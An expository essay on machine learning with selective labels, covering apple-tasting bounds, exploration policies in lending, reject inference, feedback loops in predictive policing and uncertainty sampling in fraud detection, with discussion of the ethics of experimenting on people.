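Take an ordinary learner that would make at most M₊ false acceptances and M₋ false rejections if it saw every label. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, report that Helmbold and colleagues can turn it into an apple taster whose expected number of mistakes over T apples is at most

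M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

The square root comes from balancing two kinds of mistake. Suppose the learner tastes each apple it would otherwise discard with probability p. It then wastes at most pT tastes on rotten apples. For each mistaken belief that leads it to discard good apples, it discards about 1/p of them before tasting one and discovering the error, which adds up to M₋/p mistakes. The total, pT + M₋/p, is smallest when p = √(M₋/T).

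For a lender with 10,000 applicants and an M₋ of 4, the best p is 2%. The bound then allows for 200 bad loans made to gain information and 200 good applicants turned away in the meantime, in addition to M₊. With full feedback, the lender would turn away at most four good applicants.

The number of mistakes a classifier must make depends heavily on which decision reveals the label. If every kind of applicant but one repays, a lender that approves everyone finds the exception after one default, but if only one kind repays, the lender has to keep making bad loans to find it. Raman and colleagues prove that, with separable data, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over T decisions stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T. With full feedback, the √T case doesn't occur.

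In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the order of the examples, much as an active learner does with a pool. Their example is a company that reads all its job applications before deciding whom to interview. They find four possible growth rates: constant, at most logarithmic, about √n, and n, where n is the number of examples.

A lender can't always avoid losses by choosing which applicants to test first. Suppose 10,000 applicants come in 100 kinds of 100 people each, and at most one kind repays. Testing every kind by lending to one applicant from each results in about 100 bad loans, whatever the order, while leaving a kind untested risks rejecting 100 good borrowers.

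### Approving some applicants whom the model rejects

The simplest remedy is to approve a small share of the rejected applicants at random. If the lender in the example approves 5% of them, it makes ten loans a round to the underrated group. On average the estimate rises from 60% to 65%, then 68%, then 71%, and from round 4 the lender approves everyone in the group.

Suppose a repaid loan earns 0.3 units and a default costs 0.7. Approving the whole underrated group then earns 30 units a round, while making ten random loans a round to the overrated group loses 2. Exploring pays off in the long run unless overrated groups outnumber underrated ones by more than 15 to 1.

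Kilbertus and colleagues' semi-logistic policy approves every applicant with a score of at least 0. It approves the others with the probability that a logistic regression would give for their score, so an applicant far below 0 has very little chance. When the policy learns from the outcomes, it uses importance weights to correct for these unequal chances.

They compared such policies with a fixed cut-off on records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, treating each decision as whether to grant parole. The fixed cut-off did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the randomised policies were ahead, even with their losses from exploring included. The randomised policies also granted parole to white people and to others at more similar rates. But the records probably have selective labels too, so the experiment can't show how the policies would perform on everyone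 a court might release. It also assumes a fixed population. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the harder case in which the published model changes the population it will judge next.

Random approval takes no account of how much the lender already knows about an applicant. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, concentrate the exploration where evidence is scarce. Their method, PLOT, handles each batch of applicants as follows:

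1. Train a network on the applicants approved so far and their true outcomes.
2. From the new applicants whom the network rejects, pick a random share.
3. Pretend that those applicants repaid, add them to the data, and train a copy of the network on the result.
4. Approve the applicants whom the copy accepts.
5. Discard the pretended labels and add the true outcomes of the approved applicants.

Treating new applicants as if they had already repaid raises a model's estimates less as real outcomes accumulate. For example, a lender's model might estimate an applicant's chance of repayment by averaging the outcomes of similar cases, and approve at 50%. If one of three similar borrowers has repaid, the estimate is 33%. Adding two new applicants with pretended repayments raises it to three out of five, or 60%, so the lender approves them both. If 10 of 30 similar borrowers had repaid, the same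 two applicants would raise the estimate only to 37.5%, and the lender would reject them.

Pacchiano and colleagues tested PLOT on three datasets, with 2,000 batches of 32 examples and five runs each. It matched or beat a method that never explored, one that explored at random but less often over time, and NeuralUCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to a network's predictions. Among examples that the ordinary network rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept a positive example as a negative one.

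The tasks, though, were to recognise high earners, successful marketing calls and the handwritten digit 5, and none of the datasets contained loans. Outcomes also arrived immediately, whereas a lender may wait years for them and make many more optimistic loans in the meantime. PLOT's theoretical guarantee requires every applicant's repayment probability to differ from 50% by at least a fixed amount.

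A lender can also limit its losses directly. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting how often the lender approves applicants who score below the usual cut-off, and rejecting everyone below a second, lower cut-off. This avoids the riskiest loans, but the lender gets no repayment data on a creditworthy group whose scores fall below the lower cut-off.

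### What random approvals reveal about testing

Random approvals also provide an unbiased test set. Using a rare sample of loans that a real lender had approved at random, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that testing a credit model only on previously accepted clients overstates its performance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which such tests also misrepresented the models' fairness.

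Lenders often try to fill in the missing labels with reject inference, which means guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid and training on the guesses. In the simplest version, the existing model supplies the guesses, so its mistakes about rejected applicants become training labels. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more careful version, but even that improved the model only modestly.

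Their evaluation method produced a larger gain. It combines the known outcomes of accepted clients with prior estimates for rejected ones, and using it to choose what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly uses predicted outcomes for rejected people to measure differences between groups. Both approaches depend on assumptions about people who never had a chance to repay, and lenders can test those assumptions only by approving some applicants at random.

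### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to decide where to send officers, and the incidents they find then help to determine later patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of red and black balls, whose mix represents the recorded crime in two areas:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. Red sends the day's patrol to area A, and black sends it to area B.
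2. The patrol finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If it finds one, add another ball of the same colour.
4. Repeat the next day.

If the areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols in each settles at a value that depends on the starting mix and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If the rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, all patrols end up in B, although a split in proportion to crime would send about 48% to A and 52% to B.

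This happens because the number of recorded incidents depends on both the crime rate and the number of patrols. With equal crime rates and 90% of patrols in A, 90% of recorded incidents come from A, which seems to justify the patrols. A lender that overrates a group corrects its estimate because it records defaults as well as repayments, but the urn omits patrols that find nothing.

Ensign and colleagues repair the process by drawing a second ball after each discovery and recording the incident only if the two colours differ. When 90% of patrols go to A, this rule discards on average 90% of the incidents found there and 10% of those found in B. The table shows the effect on 1,000 patrols.

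| Area | Crime rate | Patrols | Incidents found | Incidents kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| B | 11% | 100 | 11 | 9.9 |

The kept incidents have the same ratio as the crime rates, 10 to 11, and the share of patrols converges to that ratio. The repair discards about 82 of the 101 incidents in this example. Importance weights based on the patrol shares would keep all 101.

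Ensign and colleagues then simulated patrols for drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen one had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Based on estimates of drug use, the two areas would have 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. The original urn eventually sent all patrols to the first area, while the repaired one settled near sending 61% there, the share that the estimates implied.

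Because residents' crime reports don't depend on where officers patrol, including them reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If these reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the urn formula gives the first Oakland area about 66% of patrols instead of 61%.

A police department can also apply the repair without changing the prediction software, by filtering incidents before entering them. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial system, filtering centered the predictions on the right rates, although they remained noisy. All these results assume that officers and residents detect crime at its true rate in every area. Ensign and colleagues warn that the repair might fail otherwise, for example if residents of one area report fewer of the crimes they see.

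### Active learning as the remedy

Uncertainty sampling chooses cases based on how much the model might learn from them, so it can also counteract bias in the data. *Look and You Will Find It*, by Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen, tested this on simulated card payments. The true fraud rate was 10% for both men and women, but in the first training set it was 30% for one group and 5% for the other. Analysts checked 5% of each day's 3,340 payments, or 167. Most of these were the payments the model rated most suspicious, and the rest were chosen for exploration.

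Without exploration, the model directed more and more checks at the group with the inflated fraud rate. When 10% of the checks went to random payments, the checks were spread more evenly between the groups, but the model's predictions didn't improve. Seventeen random payments a day would contain fewer than two frauds on average. Uncertainty sampling produced a more balanced mix of fraudulent and honest payments in both groups, and over the 25 days it reduced the differences in the model's error rates. Using up to half of the checks for exploration improved the results further.

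Weerts and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They hadn't repeated the runs to measure the role of chance, and they assumed that analysts never make mistakes. The starting bias also favoured uncertainty sampling, because both groups were in the training data from the start. The model misestimated how common fraud was in each group, but it had not missed either group entirely. If a model confidently classified a group's payments as honest, those payments could still escape both kinds of check.

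### Experimenting on people

Exploration means making some decisions about people in order to learn from the results. One objection is that bail and credit are too serious to leave to chance. Kilbertus and colleagues agree that releasing defendants by coin flip would be unacceptable, but reply that learning requires only some chance of approval for every kind of applicant. Under the semi-logistic policy, no applicant the model would approve is denied a loan by chance.

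A lender could avoid lotteries by approving every hundredth applicant it would otherwise reject. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives the first widely applicable apple-tasting learner that makes no random choices. Applicants may still object to missing out on credit because of their place in a queue. Kozodoi and colleagues note that regulation requires lenders to use comprehensible scoring models, and queue position would be hard to defend as a reason for refusing credit.

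A more serious objection is that exploration can hurt people. A borrower who defaults is left with a debt, and a released defendant may harm someone who had no part in the decision. Limiting how far and how often the classifier explores reduces these harms but doesn't eliminate them. The best reply is that refusing to explore also hurts people, such as the 850 creditworthy applicants in the lending example. Their losses are easy to overlook because they leave no record. This reply is stronger for small loans than for bail, where one mistaken release can do far more damage than one default.

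Exploration also affects groups differently depending on what people go through when their labels are collected. Optimism gives more loans to members of a minority group the lender knows little about. If a fraud department knows little about the same group, uncertainty sampling may lead it to investigate more of them, and most of those investigated will be honest. Weerts and colleagues treat every label as equally costly to obtain and don't separately count the burden on the people investigated.

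Leaving uncertain cases to human judgement can harm the people it is meant to protect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a system that warns a lender when a prediction is uncertain, which may happen more often for groups with little training data. The lender might then refuse applicants whom the model would have approved, and those refusals could fall mainly on a protected group.

Weerts and colleagues argue that a lender or agency may also break EU law by failing to correct a biased feedback loop. They cite the Dutch tax authority, which unlawfully used citizenship in its fraud checks on childcare benefits. It scrutinised applicants without Dutch nationality more heavily and wrongly accused many of them of fraud. Weerts and colleagues caution that the rulings depend heavily on context and don't automatically apply to other systems.

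Past human decisions sometimes provide part of the missing evidence without a new experiment. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new statistical methods for evaluating a proposed system using data collected under the system it would replace. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on such data, even when the model has all the information the decision-makers had. It proposes adding training examples based on cases where experts decide consistently. For instance, if every loan officer would refuse a certain kind of applicant, the model could treat those applicants as likely to default. This avoids the cost of lending to them, but if the officers share a prejudice, the model will learn that prejudice as if it were fact.
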